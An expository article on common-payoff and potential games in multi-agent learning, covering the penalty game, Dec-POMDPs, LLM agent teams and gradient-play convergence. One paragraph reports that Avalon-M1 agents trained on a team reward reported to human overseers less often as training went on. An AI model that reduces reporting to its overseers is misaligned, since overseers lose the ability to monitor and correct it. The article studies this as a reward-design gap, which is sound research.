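# Common-payoff games and when independent learners reach the team optimum

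## Games in which every agent receives the same payoff

In a common-payoff game, also called an identical-interest game or team game, every agent receives the same payoff for each combination of actions. Examples include a fleet of driverless taxis in which every taxi is scored on the fleet's total trips, and a group of software agents trained on one shared reward. The agents have no conflict of interest, because whatever raises one agent's payoff raises every agent's payoff by the same amount.

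Agents that all receive the same payoff can still do badly. The payoff depends on their combination of actions, but each agent controls only its own action and often cannot see what the others are about to do. Agents that learn separately by trial and error can reach a combination that yields a fifth of the best possible payoff, and stay there because no agent can raise the payoff by changing its own behaviour alone.

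### The basic definitions

In the simplest case, the agents act once, at the same time, and each receives a payoff. Game theorists describe such a game in normal form, as a table of payoffs. Each of the n agents has a finite set of actions, and a joint action a consists of one action aᵢ for each agent i. Agent i's payoff function uᵢ assigns a number to every joint action. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, call the game common-payoff if uᵢ(a) = uⱼ(a) for every joint action a and every pair of agents i and j. A single function u then gives every agent's payoff.

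An agent may also randomise. A mixed strategy πᵢ gives each of agent i's actions a probability πᵢ(aᵢ), and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. In a game without states an agent's policy is simply its mixed strategy, and a joint policy π is one policy for each agent. The agents draw their actions independently, so the expected payoff of a joint policy weights each entry of the table by the chance that the agents land on it:

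U(π) = Σₐ u(a) · Πᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ)

A policy is a best response to the other agents' policies if no other policy of the same agent has a higher expected payoff against them. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The equilibrium is strict if any agent that changes its policy alone gets a lower payoff. A joint policy is team-optimal if it achieves the highest U of any joint policy. The team-optimal payoff is the largest entry in the table, because randomising only produces a weighted average of entries, which cannot exceed the largest one.

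Besides one-shot games, the normal form can represent games with many steps and partial observation. As Emmons and colleagues point out, this works if each "action" is a complete contingency plan, though the table then becomes enormous.

### The penalty game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced a small game that shows most of what can go wrong. Agent A picks a row, agent B picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell. The penalty k is a negative number.

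| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **a1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **a2** | k | 0 | 10 |

The best joint actions are the corners (a0, b0) and (a2, b2). Both are Nash equilibria, and this is no accident of the numbers. Suppose π* is team-optimal and agent i switches to some other policy πᵢ′. The result is still a joint policy, so its payoff cannot exceed the maximum:

U(πᵢ′, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ U(π*) for every agent i and every policy πᵢ′

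where π*₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except i. Since U is also agent i's own payoff, agent i has nothing to gain, and that is the whole proof. Emmons and colleagues credit the point to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who made it in their 1972 book on teams, and call it obvious. It does depend on the common payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, as Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, two agents who both cooperate get −1 each and two who both defect get −3 each, yet mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because an agent who defects alone gets 0. A common-payoff game contains no such temptation. Once a team is at its optimum, no member has a motive to leave.

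The converse fails at the centre of the table, (a1, b1), where both agents receive 2. If either agent alone changes its action, the payoff drops to 0, so (a1, b1) is a strict equilibrium even though it yields only a fifth of the best payoff. To reach a better payoff, both agents would have to move at once and towards the same corner.

Claus and Boutilier list these three pure equilibria. The game also has mixed equilibria, which can be found using the fact that an agent randomises only between actions with equal expected payoffs. If B plays b0 with probability x and b1 otherwise, A's expected payoff is 10x from a0 and 2(1 − x) from a1. These are equal at x = 1/6, where both are 5/3. The expected payoff from a2 is then k/6, which is negative, so A will not use it. By symmetry, B is indifferent between b0 and b1 when A mixes a0 and a1 in the same proportions, so this pair of strategies is an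 equilibrium. Checking the other combinations of actions in the same way gives the full list.

| Equilibrium | Payoff | Exists for | Strict? | Team-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a0, b0) | 10 | every k < 0 | yes | yes |
| (a2, b2) | 10 | every k < 0 | yes | yes |
| (a1, b1) | 2 | every k < 0 | yes | no |
| Both play their first action with probability 1/6, their middle one with 5/6 | 5/3 | every k < 0 | no | no |
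| Both play their last action with probability 1/6, their middle one with 5/6 | 5/3 | every k < 0 | no | no |
| Both play their first and last actions with probability 1/2 each | (10 + k)/2 | −10 ≤ k < 0 | no | no |
| Both play their first and last actions with probability 2/(14 + k) each, their middle one otherwise | 2(10 + k)/(14 + k) | −10 < k < 0 | no | no |

No mixed equilibrium can be strict, because an agent that is indifferent between two actions has more than one best response. The payoffs of the three pure equilibria do not depend on the penalty k. A heavier penalty changes only what happens when the agents fail to coordinate, but this was enough to make the learners that Claus and Boutilier tested more likely to end up at the mediocre equilibrium in the centre.

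### Why the agents cannot simply look up the best cell

If the payoff table is known, finding the optimum means finding its largest entry. One obstacle is the table's size. Ten agents with three actions each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint actions. Checking that a given joint action is an equilibrium takes only 20 comparisons, two alternatives for each agent, but checking that it is team-optimal may require looking at all 59,049 entries. This difference in the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of agents, and it is a major reason teams end up with equilibria that nobody has compared with the optimum.

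The other obstacle remains even when every agent knows the whole table. In the penalty game, A may aim for one good corner and B for the other, and they then receive k. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, describes this in terms of planning. A common-payoff game is an ordinary single-agent problem for a central planner that picks the joint action, but this reduction preserves only the optimal value. It does not determine which of several optimal joint actions each separate agent will aim for.

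A central learner, one program that chooses every agent's action, avoids both the mismatch and the bad equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues note that in a common-payoff game with fully observed states, it inherits the optimality guarantee of whatever single-agent algorithm it runs. But it must choose from a large joint-action space (three agents with six actions each already give 216 joint actions), and it needs a dependable link to every agent, which physically scattered agents may not have.

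### From team theory to learning

Economists were the first to study this problem. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, analysed a particularly simple form of organisation as a first step towards analysing organisations in general, drawing on the theory of the firm, statistical decision theory, game theory and the theory of communication. In the team theory that grew out of this work, the members share one utility function but each observes a different part of the world. The designer looks for a decision rule that specifies each member's action given what it observes.

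Varaiya's 1972 review, *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, distinguished optimal rules, which maximise the team's expected utility, from "person-by-person satisfactory" rules, which no single member can improve by changing its own part. The latter are Nash equilibria. Control theorists still use a version of the term. *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures* (2026) defines person-by-person optimality as the team analogue of Nash equilibrium and the natural solution concept for players who cannot communicate before play.

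Varaiya notes that under suitable convexity and differentiability conditions, every person-by-person satisfactory rule is optimal. If a payoff is smooth and concave in all the decisions together, and no member can raise it alone, then no group of members can raise it either. The penalty game fails the concavity condition. Halfway between its two optimal corners, where each agent chooses its first or last action with equal probability, the expected payoff is (10 + k)/2, which is below 10. A concave function would stay at its maximum everywhere between two points that attain it.

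Control theory added a harder case, in which one agent's action changes what another agent observes. Simpler teams have linear optimal rules when the noise is Gaussian, the observations are linear and the payoff is quadratic. Hans Witsenhausen showed that in the harder case the best rule may be nonlinear even under these conditions. Yu-Chi Ho and K. C. Chu showed that linear rules are again optimal if each agent also knows whatever was known to the agents whose actions affect its observations. All of this work was mathematical and assumed known payoffs. Little of it had reached practice by 1972, when Varaiya could point to only two regularly cited applications, one to airline reservations and one to a sales organisation.

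In the 1990s Craig Boutilier, first alone and then with Caroline Claus, asked what happens when the agents have to learn the payoffs by playing the game repeatedly.

### Two kinds of learner

Claus and Boutilier distinguish learners by what they observe. An independent learner uses only its own actions and rewards, and the state if there is one. In the penalty game it keeps three estimates, one for each of its actions. A joint-action learner also sees the other agents' actions. It keeps nine estimates there, one for each pair of actions, and counts how often its partner has chosen each action.

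If the partners keep their strategies fixed, an independent learner faces a single-agent problem in which each of its actions has a fixed average payoff. When the partners are also learning, they vary how often they choose each action, so those averages change and the learner's past experience becomes outdated.

Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which also observe their partner's actions, on a two-by-two game that pays 10 if the agents match and 0 if they do not. In results averaged over 100 trials, the independent learners coordinated quickly, on each of the two equilibria about half the time, and the joint-action learners were only somewhat faster. The extra information helps little because a joint-action learner chooses its own action by averaging its payoff estimates for the joint actions over its beliefs about the partner, and that average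 is roughly what an independent learner would have estimated.

### Two ways to update

Q-learning, which Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, trace to Watkins and Dayan's work of 1992, keeps a running estimate Q of what each action is worth. After taking action aᵢ and receiving payoff r, the learner moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards r:

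Q(aᵢ) ← Q(aᵢ) + α (r − Q(aᵢ))

Suppose k = −10, α = 0.1 and A's estimate for a0 starts at 0. If A plays a0 and B plays b0, the payoff is 10 and the estimate rises to 1. If B plays b2 the next time A plays a0, the payoff is −10 and the estimate falls to −0.1. An independent learner will now tend to avoid a0, even though a0 is part of an optimal joint action. A joint-action learner would have recorded the two payoffs separately, under (a0, b0) and (a0, b2).

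In a game with states, the target also includes future payoffs. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, aᵢ) for each state s and each of its own actions aᵢ, and replaces r in the bracket with r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the learner's own actions a′ in that state, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later payoffs count.

The learner also needs a rule for choosing actions based on its estimates while still trying every action often enough to estimate its value. Claus and Boutilier used Boltzmann exploration, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(aᵢ)/T). At a high temperature T, the choice is close to uniformly random, and as T falls, the learner settles on the action with the highest estimate.

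A policy-gradient learner skips the estimates and adjusts the policy itself. Its policy has parameters θᵢ, for instance the action probabilities or the weights of a neural network, and it nudges them in the direction that raises the expected payoff fastest:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + η ∂U/∂θᵢ

The step size η is a small positive number. The learner does not know U, but it can estimate the gradient from play as r · ∂ log πᵢ(aᵢ)/∂θᵢ, the payoff times the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. In gradient play, all agents take such steps simultaneously. Because they share one payoff function, their steps combine into a single uphill step on U if their step sizes are equal.

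An example from Emmons and colleagues illustrates this with two taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. The first taxi serves the work trip with probability p, the second with probability q, and each otherwise takes the home trip. In one version, the first taxi has a permit only for the work entrance and the second only for home. The expected payoff is then U = 1 + p − q. The gradients are +1 for p and −1 for q wherever the taxis start, so gradient play goes straight to the optimum. In another version, both taxis have both permits, and the payoff depends only on whether they split up. Now U = 1 + p + q − 2pq, and the first taxi's gradient is 1 − 2q. It points towards work if the second taxi mostly drives home, and towards home if the second taxi mostly drives to work. The gradient is zero if the second taxi chooses each trip with equal probability.

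### Settling and settling well

Claus and Boutilier asked whether learners like these are guaranteed to converge and, if so, whether they converge to optimal equilibria. Learners can converge without reaching an optimal equilibrium, so the two questions need separate measures. The equilibrium gap is the most that any single agent could gain by changing its own policy, and it is zero when the learners have settled on an equilibrium. The optimality gap is the difference between the team-optimal payoff and the payoff the team gets. At the centre of the penalty game, the equilibrium gap is 0 and the optimality gap is 8. Trying out one agent's alternatives at a time is enough to measure the equilibrium gap. Measuring the optimality gap requires knowing the payoff of the best joint policy, and a team that has settled at the centre may never have received that payoff of 10.

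## Checking whether a group of AI agents shares one payoff

The guarantee that a team's optimum is an equilibrium depends on the agents sharing one payoff, so anyone who builds or judges a team has to check first that they do. Agents described as cooperative may still have different payoffs. One agent may incur a penalty that the others do not, receive an extra reward, discount the future more heavily, or work for a user with different aims. Some of these differences do not harm learning, but others create a completely different game.

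### Three ways to model cooperative AI

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is a common-payoff game in which the situation changes over time and each agent sees only part of it. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, build it from a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and the joint action, a rule for what each agent observes, a discount factor γ and a single reward function R. Each agent's policy uses only that agent's own history of observations and actions. The agents maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards:

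J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

A Dec-POMDP has one reward function R and one discount factor γ for all agents, so it is a common-payoff game by definition, as Garrido-Merchán points out. It cannot represent a penalty that only one agent receives. It also does not specify how agents with the same payoff come to have compatible policies.

Hayler and colleagues illustrate that second gap with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can end the game for a joint reward of 1, switch on a light without affecting the reward, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too, which reduces the reward by 5. Bob then either guesses the animal, which adds 10 if he is right and subtracts 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess, which adds 0.5. Two agents that agree on what the light means can earn 10. Without an agreement, the sensible choice is to remove the wall and earn 5. In one episode Gemini 3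 Pro, as Alice, used the light to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean "dog". They failed purely because they did not coordinate, since their payoffs were identical throughout.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning with a team reward, designers create a common payoff by rewarding every agent for the team's result. Several groups now train language models this way. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a "CEO" agent that can hire up to eight specialists, with every agent running on the same 120-billion-parameter model. Individual tool calls can earn rewards, so the agents would otherwise have different reward streams. Zarov and colleagues train every agent on the sum of these streams, without estimating each agent's contribution. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Zarov and colleagues contrast their approach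 with Kimi K2.5, whose developers trained only the orchestrating agent and froze its subagents because they found it unclear which agent deserved credit and feared unstable training.

In other teams, each agent has its own policy. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, trained language-model agents on a joint reward in Minecraft, web search and tool use. A central component estimates the team's value during training, but each agent later acts on its own history. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes a method that scores each joint attempt against comparable attempts and uses the same score to update every agent. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) treats a planner, writer, reviewer, coder and tester as a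 Dec-POMDP. All five see the task brief and the approved facts, and each keeps a private scratchpad.

A team reward covers only what the designers chose to measure. In Chen and colleagues' formulation, only the user knows part of the state, and the reward depends only on the part that the system can access, so a wish the user never expresses has no effect on the team's payoff. The payoff can also leave out reporting to the people who oversee the team. As training went on, Zarov and colleagues' agents reported to human overseers less often in two of three test scenarios, although they kept refusing harmful actions. The researchers suspect the decline occurred because nothing in training rewarded such reporting, but their experiments do not isolate the cause.

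Assistance games, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, involve at least one human and at least one robot. Emmons and colleagues list them among common-payoff games because each robot's payoff is assumed to be exactly the human's, even if the robot must learn what that is. Suppose a household robot does not know whether its owner wants tea or coffee. If it brings the wrong drink, both get a lower payoff, so its ignorance does not create a conflict of interest.

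The assumption is harder to apply when two people live in the house. If one wants the heating on and the other wants it off, "the human's payoff" no longer refers to a single function. A designer could give the robot the average of their payoffs, but then the robot's payoff matches neither person's. If the designer instead trains the robot on a fixed approximation of what one owner wants, the robot's payoff differs from the owner's wherever the approximation is wrong.

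### Testing for identical payoffs

The first step is to list everything in each agent's training objective: the team reward, any private penalties or bonuses, and the discount factor. The game is common-payoff if, under any joint policy, these give all agents the same total. Reading the reward code for terms that depend on which agent is acting is more reliable than comparing logged totals, because logs can show a difference but cannot rule one out for joint policies the agents never tried.

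In Avalon-M1, besides the collective reward, Zarov and colleagues apply a penalty of 0.1 per token to a turn with a malformed tool call and 0.05 per token to a step whose tool call raises an error. If these penalties apply only to the agent that made the bad call, the agents' payoffs are no longer identical. A further penalty, for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allows, applies to the whole attempt, so it does not make their payoffs differ.

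The discount factor is easier to overlook. In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019) require a team to share a discount factor as well as a cost function. Suppose two agents receive identical rewards and must choose between a plan that gives 3 now and one that gives 4 a step later. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the later reward at 3.6 and prefers to wait, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 values it at 2 and prefers the immediate reward.

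### Testing for a potential

Agents with different payoffs may still behave, as far as learning is concerned, as if they were climbing a common hill. A game has a potential if there is one function φ of the joint action that records exactly how much any agent gains or loses by changing its own action:

uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every pair of its actions and every combination a₋ᵢ of the others' actions. In a common-payoff game, the payoff itself is a potential.

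We can test whether a potential φ exists without finding it. We pick two agents and two actions for each, and hold every other agent's action fixed. The first agent switches actions, then the second does, then the first switches back, then the second does. After each move, we record how much the payoff changed for the agent that moved. If φ exists, each change equals the change in φ, so the four changes sum to zero because φ returns to its starting value. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved the converse in 1996: if every such loop sums to zero, the game has a potential.

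The prisoner's dilemma passes. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) uses these payoffs, with A's first in each cell:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Both agents start by cooperating. A defects and gains 1, then B defects and also gains 1, going from −3 to −2. A then returns to cooperation and loses 1, and so does B. The four changes sum to 0, and the number of defectors serves as a potential. Its maximum is at mutual defection, which is worse for both agents than mutual cooperation. A potential therefore shows which direction learners will move, but its maximum need not be good for the group.

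Matching pennies is not a common-payoff game. Each agent picks heads or tails. Agent A receives 1 if the choices match and −1 if they differ, and agent B receives the opposite.

| | B: heads | B: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **A: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A starts on heads and B on tails. A switches to tails, B switches to heads, A goes back to heads, and B goes back to tails. Each player gains 2 with each of their own switches, so the gains sum to 8 even though both players end where they started. A potential function would have to rise at all four switches and still return to its starting value, which is impossible, so the game has no potential function.

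A two-by-two game has only one loop to check. Ten agents with three actions each have more than 2.6 million. One loop with a non-zero sum is enough to show that no potential exists, so a random sample of loops is a sensible first step, but a sample cannot prove that a potential exists. That takes an argument from the structure of the payoffs. For example, suppose that every agent receives the common payoff u minus a private cost cᵢ that depends only on its own action. The payoffs are no longer identical, but the game has the potential

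φ(a) = u(a) − Σⱼ cⱼ(aⱼ)

because when agent i changes its action, the only cost in the sum that changes is its own.

The test can fail just because the agents' rewards are scaled differently. If A receives 1 for matching B's choice and B receives 2 for the same match, both agents prefer the same outcomes, yet the loop sums to 2 or −2, depending on direction, instead of 0. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) covers such cases with weighted potentials, where each agent's gain equals the change in φ times a fixed positive factor specific to that agent. Similar rescaling also occurs in training. Dr. MAS, a method described by Chen and colleagues, normalises each agent's learning signal by that agent's own reward statistics.

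### Why a potential in every state is not enough

In a game with states, agents choose policies, and an action affects future rewards as well as the current one. Write Vᵢ(s, π) for agent i's expected discounted reward from state s under joint policy π. Leonardos and colleagues call the game a Markov potential game if there is a function Φ such that

Vᵢ(s, πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(s, πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

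for every agent, every state and every choice of policies. Every Dec-POMDP has such a function, namely the team's value. It is tempting to test the rewards in each state separately and declare the game a Markov potential game if they all pass. That does not work, and the prisoner's dilemma shows why.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* repeats the dilemma with the payoffs above and adds a state that records whether both agents cooperated in the previous round. The rewards are the same in both states, so each state has a potential. The loop test now applies to policies. "Defect" always defects, "always cooperate" always cooperates, and "conditional" cooperates only if both agents cooperated in the previous round. Play starts in the state for mutual cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.9, the four moves in the loop are as follows.

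| Move | Mover's value before | Mover's value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes from "defect" to "conditional" while B plays "conditional" | −18 | −10 | +8 |
| B goes from "conditional" to "always cooperate" while A plays "conditional" | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| A goes from "conditional" to "defect" while B plays "always cooperate" | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| B goes from "always cooperate" to "conditional" while A plays "defect" | −30 | −21 | +9 |

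The changes sum to 27, so the repeated game is not a Markov potential game. For a general discount factor γ, the sum is 3γ/(1 − γ), which is zero only when γ = 0, meaning that the agents ignore the future. In the repeated game, B's policy influences how A's current action affects A's later payoffs, and a potential for a single round cannot account for this.

Leonardos and colleagues give a starker counterexample, in which the agents' actions have no effect on their current rewards. In state 0, A receives 2 and B receives 0. In state 1, B receives 2 and A receives 0. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the state changes if their picks differ. Each state has a potential when considered alone, because its rewards are constant. But A does better in state 0 and B does better in state 1, so the agents are playing matching pennies to determine the next state. Suppose both pick 0 whenever they are in state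 1, so that they stay there. From state 0, with a discount factor of 0.9, A gains 18 by turning a mismatch into a match, and B gains 18 by turning a match into a mismatch. The gains around the four-move loop sum to 72, whereas a potential would require them to sum to zero. Leonardos and colleagues use a different proof that this is not a Markov potential game. Every such game has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, and this one has none.

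Testing states one at a time can also make agents that share a payoff appear to be in conflict. Leonardos and colleagues construct a Markov potential game with a state in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. In the next state, each agent receives what the other received in the first, scaled up to cancel the discounting, so their total discounted payoffs over the two states are identical.

A game is a Markov potential game if the agents have identical rewards and a common discount factor, whatever the transitions. It is also one if every state has a potential and the agents' actions do not affect which state comes next. *Gradient play in stochastic games* considers agents that each control a local state and choose actions based only on that state. Their game is a Markov potential game if each agent's reward is a common function plus a term that depends only on the other agents' states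 and actions.

Wireless users who share a channel are an example. Each user's local state is its battery level sᵢ, and its action aᵢ is its transmission power. Its reward is its data rate plus a multiple α of its battery level. With gⱼ for the strength of user j's signal path, the data rate splits into two parts:

log(1 + gᵢaᵢ / (1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ gⱼaⱼ)) = log(1 + Σⱼ gⱼaⱼ) − log(1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ gⱼaⱼ)

The first part is the same for every user, and user i cannot affect the second. The potential is the first part plus α times the sum of all the battery levels. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses a similar condition for agents that see only noisy observations of their own states.

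These conditions help to sort harmless individual rewards from harmful ones. A private cost still fits a potential if it depends only on the agent's own policy. The error penalties in Avalon-M1 may not, if each agent pays for its own errors, because the agents share a filesystem: one specialist can move a file and cause another's tool call to fail. By contrast, some individual bonuses are safe even when the agents affect each other's states. Suppose that agent i receives an extra γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s) whenever the state changes from s to s′, where hᵢ is a fixed, bounded score for each state. Over an endless run, all but one of the terms cancel:

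Σₜ γᵗ (γhᵢ(sₜ₊₁) − hᵢ(sₜ)) = −hᵢ(s₀)

No policy can change the starting state s₀, so the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's value. The team's original value is still a potential, even if each agent has a different hᵢ. Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced bonuses of this form in 1999. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the guarantee from Ng and colleagues requires the score to stay fixed throughout learning. A language model that keeps adjusting the bonuses during training breaks that requirement.

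### Common-interest and weakly acyclic games

If there is no potential, the agents may still agree on what is best. Yongacoglu and colleagues define a common-interest game as one in which some joint policy is best for every agent from every starting state, and every other joint policy is strictly worse for every agent, with costs summed over starting states. The agents may rank the remaining joint policies differently. Here is a version of their example, with costs turned into payoffs:

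| | B: 1 | B: 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A: 1** | −1, −2 | −2, −3 |
| **A: 2** | −2, −3 | 1, 2 |

Both agents like (2, 2) best. In the four-move loop from (1, 1), the moving agent's payoff changes by −1 for A, +5 for B, −3 for A and +1 for B. These changes sum to 2 rather than 0, so the game has no exact potential. As in a common-payoff game, the agents may not reach the outcome they both like best, because (1, 1) is also a strict equilibrium.

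A game is weakly acyclic if, from any joint action, some sequence of moves leads to an equilibrium, with each move made by a single agent that gains from it. Every finite game with a potential is weakly acyclic, because each such move raises the potential, which cannot rise forever. You can check a small game by drawing an arrow for each profitable single-agent move and seeing whether every cell of the payoff table has a path to an equilibrium. In a game with states, deterministic joint policies replace the cells.

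Adding a third action, X, to matching pennies shows how the two ideas differ. Both agents receive 10 if both choose X, and both receive y if only one does.

| | B: heads | B: tails | B: X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | y, y |
| **A: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | y, y |
| **A: X** | y, y | y, y | 10, 10 |

With y = −5, this is a common-interest game because both agents prefer (X, X) to every other outcome. It is not weakly acyclic, because agents that start on heads and tails can only cycle through the four original cells. An agent that switched to X alone would lower its own payoff. With y = 2, either agent gains by switching to X, and the other then gains by following. The game is now weakly acyclic, although the payoff changes around the original loop still sum to 8, which rules out a potential. The prisoner's dilemma is weakly acyclic because it has a potential, but it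 is not a common-interest game, since each agent most prefers to defect alone.

The table shows which properties of a common-payoff game survive in each wider class.

| Class | One function tracks every agent's gains | A pure equilibrium exists | One joint policy is best for every agent | Profitable single-agent moves lead to an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-payoff game, including every Dec-POMDP | Yes, the payoff itself | Yes | Yes | Always |
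| Potential game or Markov potential game | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Always |
| Weighted potential game | Up to a fixed positive factor for each agent | Yes | Not necessarily | Always |
| Game with a potential in every state, but no other guarantee | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Common-interest game | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
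| Weakly acyclic game | Not necessarily | Yes | Not necessarily | Along at least one path from every starting point |

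## What independent gradient learners are guaranteed to reach

When agents learn separately, each follows the gradient of its own payoff. If the game has a common payoff or a potential, these gradients are all components of the gradient of one function, so the agents jointly perform gradient ascent on that function. Under fairly mild conditions, this brings them close to an equilibrium, but not necessarily to the team optimum. The conditions that would ensure they reach the optimum fail in almost every finite game where the agents' choices interact.

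### Separate gradients form a single gradient

Let θᵢ be the parameters of agent i's policy and Uᵢ(θ) its expected payoff when the agents' parameters are θ = (θ₁, …, θₙ). If the game has a potential Φ, any change by agent i alone changes Uᵢ and Φ by the same amount. This also holds for very small changes, so the two functions have the same slope in agent i's parameters:

∂Uᵢ/∂θᵢ = ∂Φ/∂θᵢ

Putting the agents' gradients side by side gives the whole gradient of Φ:

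(∂U₁/∂θ₁, …, ∂Uₙ/∂θₙ) = ∇Φ(θ)

If all agents step at the same time with step size η, the joint parameters move by η∇Φ(θ), as if a single program were doing gradient ascent on Φ. The agents do not need to know that Φ exists. In a common-payoff game, Φ is the payoff U itself. If the agents' step sizes differ, the joint step no longer follows the steepest direction, but it still points in a direction that increases Φ.

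The step must be small enough for the slope at its start to predict the change in payoff well over the whole step. For example, the two taxis that both have permits for both trips earn U = 1 + p + q − 2pq, where p and q are their probabilities of serving the work trip. They start at p = 0.41 and q = 0.40. With a step size of η = 0.1, after 26 steps one taxi always drives to work and the other always drives home, which earns the maximum of 2. With η = 2, each taxi reacts too strongly to the other's previous probability. After two steps both always drive home, then both always drive to work, and they alternate forever with a payoff of 1.

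With small enough steps and exact gradients, the potential, which in a common-payoff game is the team's payoff, never falls. The team therefore never ends up with a lower payoff than it started with, which is a good reason to start from a competent policy. The agents also cannot cycle, because the potential never falls. In games without a potential, the agents' separate gradients need not combine into the gradient of a single function, and the learners may cycle indefinitely.

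### Why the climb ends at an equilibrium

The simplest case to analyse is direct parameterization, in which an agent's parameters are its action probabilities. A gradient step may produce values that are negative or do not sum to one, so after each step the agent replaces them with the nearest valid set of probabilities.

In a game without states, the slope of U in the probability πᵢ(aᵢ) is the expected payoff of action aᵢ against the other agents' current policies. Call it gᵢ(aᵢ). Since U is linear in agent i's own probabilities, switching to any other policy πᵢ′ changes the payoff by exactly

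Σ (πᵢ′(aᵢ) − πᵢ(aᵢ)) gᵢ(aᵢ), summed over agent i's actions.

Gradient play stops at a stationary point, a joint policy at which no agent can raise the common payoff by making a small change to its own policy. Because the payoff is linear in each agent's policy when the others are held fixed, no large change by a single agent can raise it either. The stationary points are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria.

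In a game with states, an agent's value is not linear in its own policy, because the policy also affects which states the agent visits. *Gradient play in stochastic games* shows that the conclusion survives if every state has a positive chance of being visited under every joint policy. The proof uses an inequality called gradient domination:

Uᵢ(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(θ) ≤ C · max (θ̄ᵢ − θᵢ) · ∂Uᵢ/∂θᵢ

The maximum is over all policies θ̄ᵢ open to agent i. The factor C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the agents visit a state after agent i's switch to how often they visited it before. If the slope is not positive in any direction agent i is permitted to move, the right-hand side is zero, so no switch by agent i can raise the team's payoff.

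For a single agent, this inequality is enough to prove global optimality, because θᵢ′ can be any policy, including the optimal one, which makes the left-hand side the whole distance to the optimum. With several agents, the inequality holds only while the others keep their policies fixed. Leonardos and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to extending the single-agent proofs to teams.

The centre of the penalty game shows the difference. Suppose a central learner, with one probability for each of the nine cells, has put everything on (a1, b1). Moving a small probability δ from there to (a0, b0) raises its expected payoff by 8δ, so it leaves at once. Separate learners cannot move probability straight to the corner. If each shifts δ from its middle action to its first one, they reach the corner with probability only δ², and they often mismatch:

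U = 10δ² + 2(1 − δ)² = 2 − 4δ + 12δ²

The payoff falls from 2 to a minimum of 5/3 at the mixed equilibrium (δ = 1/6) and does not return to 2 until δ = 1/3, so gradient ascent does not cross this dip.

### How many steps it takes

For a Markov potential game with rewards between 0 and 1, *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that the equilibrium gap tends to zero and bounds the time needed. With step size η = (1 − γ)³ / (2 Σ|Aᵢ|), the average squared equilibrium gap over the run is at most ε² once the number of steps T satisfies

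T ≥ 64 M² (Φmax − Φmin) |S| Σ|Aᵢ| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

Here |S| is the number of states, |Aᵢ| is the number of agent i's actions, and Φmax − Φmin is the range of the potential. M measures how much the agents' policies can change how often they visit each state.

In a common-payoff game without states, ten agents with three actions each have Σ|Aᵢ| = 30 and M = 1. For ε = 0.1, the separate learners' bound is 192,000 steps. The bound for a central learner contains the number of joint actions, 59,049, in place of 30. The separate learners' bound grows with the sum of the action counts, while the central learner's bound grows with their product. However, the central learner's bound is for getting close to the team optimum, while the separate learners' bound is for getting close to an equilibrium.

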